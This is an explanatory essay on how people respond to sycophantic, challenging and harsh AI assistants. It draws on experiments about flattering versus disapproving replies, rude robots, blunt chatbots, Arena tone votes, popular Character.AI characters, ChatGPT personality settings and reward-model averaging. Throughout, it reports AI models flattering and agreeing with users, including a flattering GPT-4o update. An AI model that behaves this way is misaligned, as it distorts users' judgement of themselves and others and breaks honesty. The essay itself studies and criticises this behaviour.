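When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

These differences could come from the flattery, the disapproval or both, since there was no neutral condition. The researchers found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues later compared sycophantic with neutral replies in an experiment with 1,099 people and found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The outcomes aren't identical, but the contrast makes it plausible that part of what Cheng and colleagues measured was the benefit of being told "you were wrong", which the ratings don't capture.

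The benefit is less certain in the real conflicts, because the AI had only one person's account and a disapproving reply could push that person to apologise for something they hadn't done.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style didn't significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This is at most a hint that content matters more than manner, because a machine-like reply isn't necessarily rude. People rated the same reply higher when they believed a human had written it, but that belief didn't significantly change how much sycophancy affected their judgement.

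People don't seem to notice whether an assistant is sycophantic. According to Stanford University (2026), participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs objective at the same rate. Sycophancy also had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. The people who picked the challenging assistant in the three-way choice did associate it with objectivity, but they had just tried all three side by side, a comparison that someone who uses only one assistant can't make.

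### Who likes being challenged

None of these experiments has found a reliable way to identify people who want a challenging assistant. Cheng and colleagues tested whether demographics, personality or attitudes to AI changed how much more highly people rated the sycophantic replies, and found that none did so significantly. In the three-way choice, the preference for sycophancy held across the topics people brought. Whether someone wants to be challenged may depend on something the researchers didn't measure, such as how committed they are to a project or how often they have had bad results from polite advice.

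Individual ratings also overlapped a good deal between groups. In the study of real conflicts, people rated their likelihood of returning 0.61 points higher on average after sycophantic conversations, but the margin of error on that figure implies a standard deviation of about two points. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who heard disapproval will be keener to return than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about four times in ten.

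Each participant used only one kind of AI, so this result doesn't mean that four people in ten prefer disapproval. Someone who gave the disapproving AI a six might have given the sycophantic one a seven. To count the people who prefer a challenging assistant, researchers need to let the same person try both, as Ibrahim and colleagues did.

### Whether a choice of styles would reduce sycophancy

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from the three-way choice that offering personality or style options is unlikely to curb sycophancy enough, because most people who have tried the alternatives will still choose a sycophantic one. They want developers to reduce sycophancy in the models themselves. Their experiment partly supports this, since the harms they found will reach most users if most pick the flattering option.

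Whether a menu increases or reduces the use of sycophantic assistants depends on what it replaces. If users chose as these participants did, a menu would cut the share using a sycophantic assistant from 100% to about 55% at a company that now gives everybody one, but raise it from zero to about 55% at a company that now gives everybody a neutral one. The experiment had no group without a choice, so it can't show which comparison applies to a real product. A sycophantic default may be closer to what people have now, since even Naveed and Fain's baseline agreed with users well over half the time, though a real default is probably less flattering than an assistant built to flatter.

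Real menus of assistants also have labels, whereas the participants chose without knowing what any of the assistants was for, after nine turns of conversation in all. Fewer people might choose an option called "tells you what you want to hear", but a company would be more likely to call it "supportive". People might also choose differently after living with the results. The novelist could prefer the sycophantic assistant on the evening she describes her quarrel, then switch after her fortieth rejection.

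Even if a menu of styles doesn't curb sycophancy, it can still be useful to the 20% or 25% who want something other than flattery. Removing the flattering option would protect the majority and could leave the challenging one available. The harder cases are people who would benefit from challenge but don't choose it, and people who choose the challenging option but then press the assistant until it agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether clear descriptions of each style, prompts to reflect or warnings about later effects would change what people pick.

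## Experiments with rude, blunt and teasing machines

The challenging assistants in those experiments were polite by design, so the results can't show how people react to harshness. Other researchers have varied a machine's manner, testing bossy chatbots, rude robots and sarcastic products. People usually liked the harsher version less. But in two laboratory studies they worked harder or did better with a rude robot, and in another they didn't much mind sarcasm from a machine they saw as an equal.

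### Blunt advice and reactance

Reactance is the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. It can make good advice backfire. Someone told not to eat a pizza may want it more, because eating it would show that the decision is still theirs.

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's manner affects this. In the study, 158 people in the United States imagined two situations in which they were about to break a resolution. In one, for example, a person with high blood pressure has decided to eat better but plans a fast-food dinner. Participants told a chatbot the plan, and GPT-4o replied in a sentence or two, using one of three styles.

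The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese", and named the healthier option. The polite one might say that it respected the choice, then ask whether the user had considered a salad. In the third style, which the researchers call "verbal leakage", the chatbot let a blunter opinion slip out and then corrected it. In one reply, it described a user as "splurging on a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase".

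All three styles challenged the user by objecting to their plan. The direct style was also harsh, in the sense of domineering, and the slips of candour were closer to teasing. Participants rated the replies from 1 to 7 and described in their own words how the advice had affected their plans.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Slips of candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Felt threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
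| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers saying the person would change plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers showing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite chatbot was the most persuasive, although even it scored below the middle of the scale. The direct chatbot rarely made people furious, but it often made them more stubborn. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct".

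The direct chatbot may have failed partly because of what it said, not just how it said it. The researchers told it that it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two could mention, for example, that a salad would be nourishing. Comparing the polite chatbot with the one that had slips of candour is fairer, since both could give reasons, and the polite one still did better.

The drawbacks of politeness showed up mostly in what people wrote. Some called the polite chatbot bland, generic or patronising, and a few wanted it to be firmer. One said they would probably forget its advice. The chatbot's candid slips divided people more sharply. Some compared it to a sarcastic friend and liked being called out. Others found it snarky or rude, and one person felt so shamed by a reply about food that they said they would probably not eat.

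The evidence that the slips annoyed people is stronger than the evidence that they engaged them. When participants rated whether a reply had grabbed their attention and made them stop and think, the slips averaged 3.48, politeness 3.39 and directness 3.28, and these differences could easily be chance. Boredom might matter more to someone who gets a reminder every day for a year than to these participants, who each saw two replies in about eight minutes.

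### Servants, partners and rivals

People tolerate teasing from a friend that they would resent from a waiter. Crystal Lee and Yung-Cheng Shen looked for a similar difference with AI products in four experiments published in *Psychology & Marketing*. Dolan (2026) writes in *How giving AI a personality changes the way consumers buy* that they started from social dominance theory, the idea that people like clear hierarchies and want to stay above the tools they use.

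In the first experiment, 634 people looked at a fitness robot that a simulated online shop presented as a servant, a partner or a competitor. People found the competitor the most threatening. It weakened their sense of being in charge, and they were least willing to buy it. The servant did best, with the partner close behind.

The second experiment, with 637 people, gave a programming robot either sharp angles or soft curves. The curves made the competitor noticeably less threatening but made very little difference to the servant, which was barely threatening to begin with.

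The third experiment, which varied the robot's jokes, is the most relevant to harshness. Its 643 participants interacted with an AI that used either friendly humour or sarcasm and teasing. Sarcasm made the servant robot much less appealing, because people expected deference from it, but did little harm to the partner robot's appeal, because people took its jokes as banter between equals.

Lee and Shen also found an exception to the competitor's poor sales. Dolan reports that highly motivated people sought out AI that challenged their abilities. This fits the idea that people committed to a goal want to know how far they still have to go. But a chess robot can beat its owner politely, so the exception is better evidence of a taste for challenge than of a taste for harshness.

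Other consumer research is partly consistent with this. *Complement or substitute?* found that people resist AI more when it seems like a substitute for humans, which fits the threat explanation. In three experiments on customer-service chatbots, Shin, Bunosso and Levine (2023) found that friendly humour made people more satisfied with the service. Aggressive humour may have made the chatbot more interesting, but it didn't bring the same benefit. We would expect this from Lee and Shen's third experiment, since a customer-service chatbot's role is much like a servant's.

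If these results carry over to general assistants, the same joke could succeed or fail depending on how the conversation began. An assistant that normally looks up facts and corrects punctuation is in the servant's position, so a sneer from it would be out of place unless the user had first changed the relationship by asking for a roast.

Willingness to buy is a poor measure of use, however. People may enjoy racing a competitive robot they wouldn't have bought, or buy one and then not use it. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), which followed people's exercise over time, found that participants didn't take the AI seriously as someone to compare themselves with, because they knew it wasn't making any real effort. Human partners motivated them more strongly but sometimes discouraged them, while the AI gave milder, steadier encouragement. A competitor persona might therefore attract motivated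 people without pushing them much.

### Effort and performance with rude robots

How much people like a rude machine doesn't always match how well they do with it. The best-known example is a study of an exercise robot. Rea, Schneider and Kanda (2021), in *Is this all you can do?*, had 24 people do squats in front of a robot that encouraged them with polite or impolite phrases. Participants exercised harder with the impolite robot and felt competitive with it. They found the polite robot friendly, but sometimes unconvincing and insincere.

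The experiment had only 24 participants, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. The result also covers only effort during the experiment, and getting someone to do more squats in one session does little good if they skip the next session.

In an older experiment described by the World Economic Forum (2018), volunteers first talked with a robot that was either pleasant or contemptuous. The contemptuous robot even made negative comments about their intelligence. The volunteers then worked on a task while the robot stood at the edge of their vision. Only those with the contemptuous robot improved.

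The robot moved the same way in both cases and wasn't coaching anyone, so useful criticism can't explain the improvement. The volunteers may have been more alert with something hostile nearby. That might help someone concentrate for a few minutes, but it wouldn't show a novelist what is wrong with a draft.

Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025), in *Robots with Attitudes*, used a task a little closer to creative work. A humanoid robot played an art teacher, and 63 people each played 12 rounds, with 30 seconds per round to draw an object for the robot to guess. A language model wrote the robot's remarks, which were either agreeable or disagreeable. The agreeable robot raised its arms and gave a thumbs-up when it guessed correctly, while the disagreeable one covered its face with its hand when it guessed wrong.

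People liked the agreeable robot more, but their intrinsic motivation, which includes how interesting and enjoyable they found the game, did not differ significantly. Becker and colleagues report no advantage for rudeness. They suggest that a robot that is both agreeable and open to new experiences can improve performance, though their evidence for that is tentative.

Rudeness also didn't make the machine seem clever. Before the main study, another 66 people read a conversation in which a chatbot tried to guess a word, either politely or with snarky comments and little interest in the game. On a scale where 0 was neutral, they rated the polite chatbot's intelligence at 0.47 and the snarky one's at 0.25. They also preferred the polite one as a teammate. This is the reverse of Amabile's finding that harsh book reviewers seem more intelligent. A harsh review can suggest that the reviewer has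 high standards, but snide comments during a guessing game don't show any judgement.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that squats depend mostly on effort, and an annoyed or competitive person may try harder. Drawing something recognisable also depends on knowing what to change. Three small studies with different robots and tasks can't establish this explanation, but if it is right, a rude writing coach would probably help less than a rude fitness coach.

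### Feedback on learning and writing

Writers talk more about the quality of criticism than about its tone. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025), people received critical feedback on their writing, with or without an AI-generated positive summary. When they explained what had influenced their revisions, they mentioned the quality of the feedback 38 times and its tone five times. Those who mentioned tone used words such as "harsh", "aggressive" and "authoritarian".

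Tone may still matter, because people may not notice how much it affects them. Of the 38 mentions of quality, 30 came from writers who received the positive summary along with the criticism. A few kind words may have made the criticism seem fairer or more useful, even to writers who believed they were responding only to the advice. The novelist would need a comparison between rude and gentle versions of the same criticism, which the experiment didn't include.

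Harshness could also remove one advantage of AI tutors, which is that some students feel less anxious with them. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) reports interviews with computer science students about human and AI tutors. Five felt more pressure or anxiety with the human, and one said that with an AI they could make many mistakes and "it wouldn't judge". These students would presumably be the first to stop using a tutor that mocked wrong answers.

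Some students also found the AI's praise motivating. One who had lacked confidence at first said that its compliments made success feel possible. Others doubted that it could care about them, and four found the human tutor more motivating. If students discount a machine's praise because they doubt it can care about them, they may discount its scorn for the same reason, but the interviews didn't cover scorn.

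### When people accept harshness

A direct chatbot's persuasiveness seems to depend on the subject of its advice. Cox and colleagues used situations that affected only the user, such as diet, sleep and spending, and others that affected society, such as flying, watering the garden and voting. People found the direct chatbot more persuasive on personal matters (2.84) than on societal ones (2.39). One participant said it "had no place in pushing me to vote or not". People may be used to bossy fitness apps but much less willing to hear the same tone about their civic duties.

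Bluntness may also be less of a problem when people are reminded that they can refuse. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Carpenter and Pascual that compared direct requests, polite requests, and direct requests followed by a reminder that the person was free to say no. People found the last kind the least threatening and complied with it most. If that holds for chatbots, "Cut the first eighteen pages. It's your book, though" could work better than the order alone or a heavily hedged suggestion.

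According to other work that Cox and colleagues discuss, people who expect an assertive machine resist its commands less. Cox and colleagues therefore suggest asking new users whether they want a "coach-like" or an "assistant-like" style. Their own experiment didn't test this, because they assigned the styles instead of letting users choose.

The case for harshness under the right conditions is plausible, but much of the evidence is what people said in artificial situations. In the reactance studies, people imagined someone else's dinner or holiday. The findings on servants, partners and sarcasm come from simulated shopping. Only the robot studies measured what people did, and the two most favourable to rudeness involved squats and a short supervised task.

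These experiments also mostly tested people who hadn't asked for harshness. Someone who types "be brutal with me" has chosen it, knows roughly what to expect and can stop at any time, which should reduce reactance. The average participant's dislike of a bossy chatbot therefore probably overstates how much someone who asked for harshness would mind it. A fairer test would recruit people who ask for harsh feedback, give them all the same criticism but in a kind tone for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' finished work as well as their ratings.

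## Votes, popular characters and stated wishes in everyday use

Researchers picked the assistant for most people in these experiments. In everyday use, people write their own requests, choose their own characters and change their own settings, so anyone who wants harshness can find it, and quite a lot of people do. Sarcastic replies win some votes, and bullies and crime bosses are among the most popular characters on one large platform. But much of this harshness is part of jokes and stories. People who complain about flattery from an ordinary assistant tend to ask it to disagree or answer plainly, and some want it to disagree gently.

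### Blind votes on tone

The website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) shows each visitor two replies to the same request without naming the models that wrote them, and the visitor votes for the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used some of these votes to study agreement. In 2025, Arena published its own analysis of tone.

A language model labeled the chatbot's side of each chat on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. Its instructions were to judge style and ignore the subject, so a calm account of a famine should count as neutral. Replies counted as negative if they were slightly dismissive, mildly critical or frustrated, and as very negative if they were angry, sarcastic, strongly dismissive or clearly critical. The table shows how often the most positive and most negative replies won.

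| Tone of reply | Against neutral replies | Against mildly negative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | won 64% | won 78% |
| Very negative | won 54% | won 65% |

Enthusiastic replies did well, as we would expect. Mildly negative replies were the least popular, and neutral ones were the second least popular. Angry and sarcastic replies did better than both, so popularity didn't fall steadily as replies became more negative.

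Arena suggests that very negative replies did well because some people ask for them, with requests such as "Roast me" or "Make fun of me", and then vote for the chatbot that complies over the one that deflects. This is plausible because chatbots rarely mock users who haven't asked for it, so requests for mockery probably make up a much larger share of the comparisons that include a very negative reply than of requests in general.

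It is still a guess, because these win rates combine every kind of request. Suppose very negative replies beat neutral ones 90% of the time when the user wanted a roast and only 30% of the time otherwise. If roasts made up 40% of the comparisons, the overall figure would be 54%, even though people disliked unrequested harshness. The figure would also be 54% if nobody had asked for a roast and voters slightly preferred a little harshness in every reply. With only a few hundred comparisons, a result this close to even could also be chance.

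The labels also allow other explanations. A very negative reply might be a villain's speech in a story, or a savage but accurate review of a business plan. Since the label covers both sarcasm and clear criticism, harsh criticism of the novelist's chapter would probably get the same label as a string of insults. And if a user asks for a roast, and one chatbot writes it while the other apologises and says it doesn't want to hurt anyone's feelings, the user may vote for the first only because it did what they asked.

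Arena acknowledges that tone may be correlated with answer quality. For example, replies that fail at a task often contain apologies or excuses, and they could lose votes because of the failure rather than the tone. A better test would rewrite the same reply in several tones and separately count the votes of people who had asked for mockery. It would also be worth running the test on newer models, because the published analysis used models from early 2025, such as Grok-3 and Claude 3.7, and a model that writes funnier insults might win more often.

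Even then, a vote would measure only approval of a single reply. After OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025, Fortune quoted a comment that flattering answers "probably win a side-by-side", although users hate constant flattery. Roasts may have the same problem. A visitor who enjoys one joke about her haircut has no reason to consider whether she would enjoy the fortieth. She also doesn't know which model wrote the joke until she has voted, so her vote can't show that she would return to that model or that the joke did her any good.

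### Popular characters

Platforms for fictional characters keep a better record of what people return to. Character.AI has more than 20 million active users, and anyone can create a character there for others to talk to. The creator writes a name, an opening message and an optional longer description, and a language model plays the character.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) collected the text creators had written for about 5.8 million of these characters. It then compared 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters, chosen by upvotes and by messages exchanged, with 1,000 chosen at random. The median popular character had exchanged about 29 million messages with users, and the median random one about 800. Here is how often certain features appeared in each group's descriptions.

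| Feature of the description | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power between character and user | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or control | 18% | 9% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

With samples this large, the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Romance could explain only part of them, even though popular characters are more often romantic and the genre often features brooding, wealthy men. If romance were the only difference, the share of characters with unequal power would rise from 16% to about 20% at most, and the share with violence from 12% to about 15%. The actual shares are 26% and 22%.

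Dark characters are more common among the platform's popular characters than among the rest, but they aren't the norm. About three-quarters of the popular characters have no power imbalance in their descriptions, and a similar share have no violence.

The categories also cover much more than harshness towards the user. Kieserman and colleagues counted a character as violent if he slapped or humiliated the user, was a ruthless soldier, or would kill to protect her. One character is described as "Violent to everyone but you", and another can be harsh "but is much nicer to you". Someone who picks these characters may want to be the one person a frightening man is kind to, rather than wanting him to be unkind to her. The researchers did find that characters were violent towards users more often than users were towards characters, but the 22% doesn't separate cruel characters from protective ones.

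Unequal power is just as broad a category. A boss can be considerate to an assistant, and a prince can be charming to a tourist, so putting the user in a weaker position does not necessarily make the character domineering.

Sometimes the harshness is there for the user to overcome. In one description, the character is abusive and hates the user, who then finds a way to make him fall in love. A Reddit user complained about a character who proposed marriage after a single compliment. The user wanted her to fall in love, "but not right away", because winning someone over is dull if it takes one message. An assistant that agrees at once may disappoint people for a similar reason, although the Reddit user wasn't asking for criticism of anything real.

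All of this evidence comes from character descriptions, not chats, so it shows what creators wanted a character to be like. The model may not play the part well, and users can take the story somewhere else, so most of the mafia boss character's 29 million messages may have little to do with his description.

The message counts come closer to measuring use than Arena's votes do, but they count messages rather than people. Some Reddit users posted screenshots showing upwards of 19 hours a day on the platform, and a few such users can add a lot to a total. Popular characters are probably also easier to find and may be better written. Creators who can write a gripping opening may also like danger in a plot. The platform could test whether the danger itself attracts people by offering otherwise identical characters with and without it and seeing which ones users return to.

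Upvotes measure approval, and none of these counts shows whether users benefited. Users' own accounts differ. One said that acting out situations that had previously set off mental health episodes was an important part of recovery. Another, who had averaged almost seven hours of use a day, felt lonelier. Neither account was specifically about harsh characters.

### Insults, villains and fans

The greetings that open chats with popular characters are more direct evidence of harshness, because many of them address the user. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers 2.1 million greetings. Four of the ten most-used characters in the dataset open with an insult or something close to a threat. Scaramouche (457 million chats) says the user must have a death wish. Sukuna (333 million) says, "Bow down before me, you fool." Alice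 the Bully (259 million) calls the user a dweeb and bumps into them on purpose, and Katsuki Bakugo (234 million) asks, "What do you want, chump?" These four account for about half of the top ten's chats.

However, Scaramouche, Sukuna and Bakugo come from video games and anime, and their fans would presumably be disappointed by polite versions. Their popularity may come more from the original stories than from a taste for insults. Alice is better evidence of that taste, since she doesn't appear to come from a famous series. The top ten also includes a psychologist who simply asks what brings the user here.

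To see how greetings generally portray the user, Lee and Joseph had two graduate students each judge 300 random greetings without knowing the purpose of the task. The students judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases, more powerful in 16.8%, and equal or unclear in the rest. Words such as "bully", "rude" and "cold" tended to describe the other characters, while the user was more often a friend or a new student.

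This pattern covers characters that hardly anyone uses, so it shows what people like to create rather than which characters become popular. Cold partners were a common theme, and one group of greetings featured a boyfriend who would rather play video games than talk to the user. But the most popular romantic plot was an innocent one about two shy people who weren't yet a couple.

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, offer some reasons why people talk to bully characters, which the counts don't show. They read 4,172 introductions on Character.AI's official Discord server and analysed 148 other posts by people under 18. One 15-year-old had discovered Alice through a YouTube video, with more than 800,000 views, where the fun comes from out-bullying her. Some young users just insulted the chatbot, but Blake and colleagues conclude that others treat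 these characters as opponents for verbal sparring.

If many of Alice's visitors come to beat her, her hundreds of millions of chats are poor evidence that people enjoy losing to her. They may want an opponent who gives them an excuse to be rude back. An assistant trained to insult people because Alice is popular would copy her rudeness without the contest that may attract her visitors.

Some young users thought the characters weren't harsh enough. One asked the company to make villains "actually evil", complaining that they would suddenly develop morals and refuse to murder anyone. As with the cruel father who keeps apologising in the novelist's story, the politeness spoils the fiction. This doesn't show that the same user wants a homework assistant without morals.

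Other posts described sad or toxic characters, including a manipulative childhood friend who makes the user feel bad. Some users wanted a good cry, while others were bored or wanted to work through anger. This fits Rozin's idea that people can enjoy unpleasant experiences they know are safe, though the experience may be less safe for a teenager who uses a cruel character to work through real distress.

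The posts also suggest that tastes change from day to day. A 14-year-old described using characters for role-play, venting and sometimes just causing chaos. Many of the young people on the server moved between characters as their moods and favourite shows changed, and they created characters for comfort as well as conflict. Preferences inferred from someone's conversation with Alice one day could easily be wrong the next.

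These are enthusiastic users on a public forum, and many of their posts were complaints or feature requests, so the posts can suggest motives but not show how common each one is. Character.AI has also changed since the researchers collected these messages and message counts. In November 2025, it barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

### What people say about flattery

Outside fiction, the clearest sign that people want less agreeable assistants is their complaints about agreeable ones. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or related behaviour and 10% was positive. Another 8% concerned custom instructions or prompts for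 reducing it.

The near-tie between complaints and praise is less informative than it looks. The researchers searched for posts using 73 keywords related to sycophancy, then estimated sentiment from lists of positive and negative words. This method can misclassify posts that quote flattery to mock it. One user was furious that ChatGPT had called a technical question "beautiful", which a word count could easily score as praise. The percentages also cover only posts selected for being about flattery, so they don't mean that a tenth of users dislike it.

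People's actions in response to flattery are more useful than the percentages. Some tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad business ideas, which it praised. Others gave the same prompt to several assistants to find one that would object. One user had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors, and was pleased with the result. Another recommended asking it for weak points, biases and anything the user might be avoiding.

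These people wanted to be challenged, and at least one said explicitly that they wanted this without harshness. The novelist could also invite challenge by asking what an agent would dislike about the first eighteen pages.

Some people did prefer a colder manner. One found that starting a custom instruction with "Be" instead of "You are" made ChatGPT sound like a robot. Another, who had switched to a rival assistant, Grok, tested it with an offensive joke and liked its honesty when it called the joke rude. But an assistant can call a joke rude without treating the user rudely, and a robotic manner needn't be unkind. Several users only wanted to get to the answer without reading compliments first.

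Others valued the warmth. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them, and Noshin and colleagues also saw complaints when ChatGPT became cold. But one user, who had been confident in a project because ChatGPT kept praising it, lost all motivation on learning that the praise meant little. Until then, this user had presumably approved of the flattery.

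Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on a much larger set of interviews, about AI in general. In December 2025, a version of Claude, the company's assistant, interviewed 80,508 Claude users. It asked whether AI could develop in any way that would go against their vision or values. Other Claude-based tools then sorted the answers by concern, and one answer could count towards several. Sycophancy came up in 10.8% of interviews, compared with 26.7% for unreliability and 22.3% for jobs and the economy.

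That is roughly 8,700 people who raised the subject without being asked, which is strong evidence that the complaint extends well beyond one Reddit forum. But 10.8% isn't the share of users who want an assistant to push back. Many people who would say yes if asked may have been more concerned about other things, such as losing their jobs. Others may worry about flattery mainly for its effect on somebody else, and it is easy to support honest criticism when other people receive it.

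Some interviewees did mean themselves. One American said Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of family problems and should have been more critical. But interviewees also valued being able to ask questions without feeling judged, and one in Brazil found it much easier to learn with "just friendly feedback". An assistant can satisfy both wishes by correcting mistakes kindly, but not if its criticism has to come with contempt.

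A slightly larger group, 11.7%, worried that AI would be too restricted. One person feared it would become too timid and "too optimized for avoiding discomfort". That person could be asking for franker replies, but the category also includes people annoyed about blocked requests, so we can't add the 11.7% to the sycophancy figure to estimate demand for harshness.

Participants in both studies were mostly people who still used these assistants, so anyone who had given up on AI because of the flattery was less likely to be included. *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for health and relationship advice. The LGBTQ+ participants reported using them less than the others did and gave sycophancy as one of their reasons. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the comparison group had only 13 people.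 Still, the result suggests that agreeable replies can lead some people to use chatbots less, even if the users who stay approve of such replies.

The wording of a question can also make people seem to want challenge. FLARE, a group concerned with AI companionship, asked 60 people whether they wanted a companion to perform for them or be present with them, and 78% chose presence. FLARE defined presence to include the freedom to push back, but also genuine attention, which few people would turn down. A respondent who wanted a good listener would therefore have given the same answer as one who wanted an argument.

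Stated wishes like these can show what people think they would approve of, but not whether they would enjoy it when it happened. Participants in the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues generally felt less good after talking to a challenging assistant. The only evidence of benefit that such wishes can provide is the speaker's own account of it.

### Tone settings and presets

A user's choice of setting is somewhat better evidence of what they want than a complaint, because they then have to use what they chose. In 2025 OpenAI added a choice of personalities to ChatGPT. ITdaily's *ChatGPT Gets Personalities* described an early one, "Cynic", as critical and sarcastic, for people who dislike excessive friendliness. "Robot" was blunt and efficient. By November the choices included Cynical, Nerdy, Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to The Independent's *OpenAI launches ‘Quirky’ new personality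 for ChatGPT* (2025).

OpenAI said it designed these personality options around how people already steered the model. If so, enough people were asking for sarcasm to justify giving it its own option. But a company might also add a sarcastic personality for publicity, and we can't tell from its existence how many people keep it switched on.

OpenAI executive Fidji Simo gave a broader reason for the choice in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, arguing that one default personality can't meet everyone's needs. Feedback OpenAI received in 2025 supports this, since some people found its models too sycophantic and others found them too cold. Çıtak (2025) reported in *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* that the company then added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji in December.

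These controls mostly affect manner, and turning down the warmth isn't a request for harshness. The novelist could set warmth and enthusiasm to "less" and still be told, with fewer exclamation marks, that her chapter was ready to send. If she wanted the assistant to notice the eighteen pages of rain, she would need to give it an instruction about content.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses, which gives a rough idea of how many people use such options. Nerdy was playful and was instructed to undercut pretension, so it was closer to teasing than the default was. But it was also enthusiastic, so we can't infer Cynical's popularity from Nerdy's. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026.

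The figure is a share of responses, not users. If Nerdy users sent twice as many messages on average as other users, they could have made up about 1.3% of users. If they sent half as many, the share would be nearly 5%. Nerdy was one of several options, so the share of users who had chosen any personality was presumably higher.

Even so, 2.5% is far below the 20% or 25% who picked the challenging assistant when Ibrahim and colleagues had people try three assistants and choose one. The comparison isn't direct because the personalities differ, but the way people choose probably matters too. Participants in the experiment had to pick one, whereas a ChatGPT user has to know that the menu exists, open it and guess from a one-word label what a personality will be like. Many people who would enjoy a more critical assistant may never select one, and some who select Cynical as a joke may forget to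 switch it off.

OpenAI could learn more from its records by looking at what people do after they choose a personality. Using Cynical at work for three months is better evidence that someone likes sarcasm than trying it for ten minutes and sending a friend a screenshot. OpenAI would have to examine the work itself to find out whether the personality helps the user.

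## What a single reward model does when users disagree

People want different things from an assistant, but the standard training procedure fits one reward model to everyone's votes. One reward model can be enough if users say what they want in their requests. Otherwise, it has to average their conflicting preferences, and it can favour a reply that leaves users worse off on average.

### Stated and unstated wishes

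If the novelist types "be brutal" above her chapter, the reward model's input includes that request along with the reply. The model can learn to score harsh criticism highly after requests like hers and poorly after ordinary ones. It can also learn this from a custom instruction or a "candid" setting, as long as developers include it in the model's input.

This only works if the people voting want the kind of reply being requested. Suppose a company pays someone who dislikes mockery to judge replies to other people's roast requests. Her votes will train the model to go easy on users who asked to be mocked. And because some people who type "be brutal" want jokes and others want corrections, the reward model still has to average their preferences.

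If the novelist pastes in her chapter without instructions, the reward model has no information about whether she wants harsh criticism. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a vote but isn't part of the reward model's input "hidden context". The voter's identity is one example. The day of the week can be another, even with a single voter, if the novelist welcomes harsh criticism on Monday and dreads it on Friday.

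### An example with two kinds of user

Suppose 80% of users value a gentle reply 1 unit more than a harsh one, and the other 20% value the harsh reply 5 units more. Users don't report these values, but each person votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own values.

The majority then votes for the gentle reply 73% of the time, and the minority 0.7%. Together, they choose it in 58.6% of votes, so the reward model scores it 0.35 higher than the harsh reply. But the average user values the gentle reply 0.2 *less* than the harsh one, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. The table sets the value of the harsh reply at zero for every user.

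| What the assistant writes | Average value per user |
|---|---|
| Always the gentle reply | −0.2 |
| Always the harsh reply | 0 |
| Whichever reply each user prefers | 0.8 |

Training on the pooled votes pushes the assistant towards the worst of these options, and collecting more votes wouldn't help. Giving everyone the better single reply would gain 0.2 units per user, while giving each user the reply that's right for them would gain a full unit.

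Even if the minority valued the harsh reply 500 units more, the gentle one would still win 58.5% of the votes. At these preference strengths, the harsh reply is better on average once the minority passes 17% of users, but it doesn't win the vote until they reach 32%. The 20% or 25% who picked the polite but challenging assistant in the three-way choice fall between those figures, though the researchers didn't measure how strongly people felt.

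All of this assumes that we can compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. The votes show only that the minority chooses very consistently. They might care five times as much as the majority, or they might just be more decisive. If we can't compare the strength of their preferences with the majority's, the average of −0.2 is meaningless, and so is the claim that the reward model was wrong.

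### Why strong preferences count for less

The trouble arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. The first unit of preference adds 23 percentage points to someone's chance of choosing a reply, but the fifth adds only about one, because the chance is already close to 100%. Pooled votes therefore give mild preferences more weight per unit than strong ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out that weight for a simplified case. They assume that a user's values are a weighted sum of a reply's features, and that the feature differences between compared replies follow a bell curve. The fitted reward model is then proportional to a weighted average of the users' values, in which users with less predictable choices count for more. The weight depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the user picks a given reply. For the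 pair in the example, p × (1 − p) is 0.197 for a user in the majority and 0.0066 for a user in the minority, about a thirtieth as much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two replies, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each reply wins against the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

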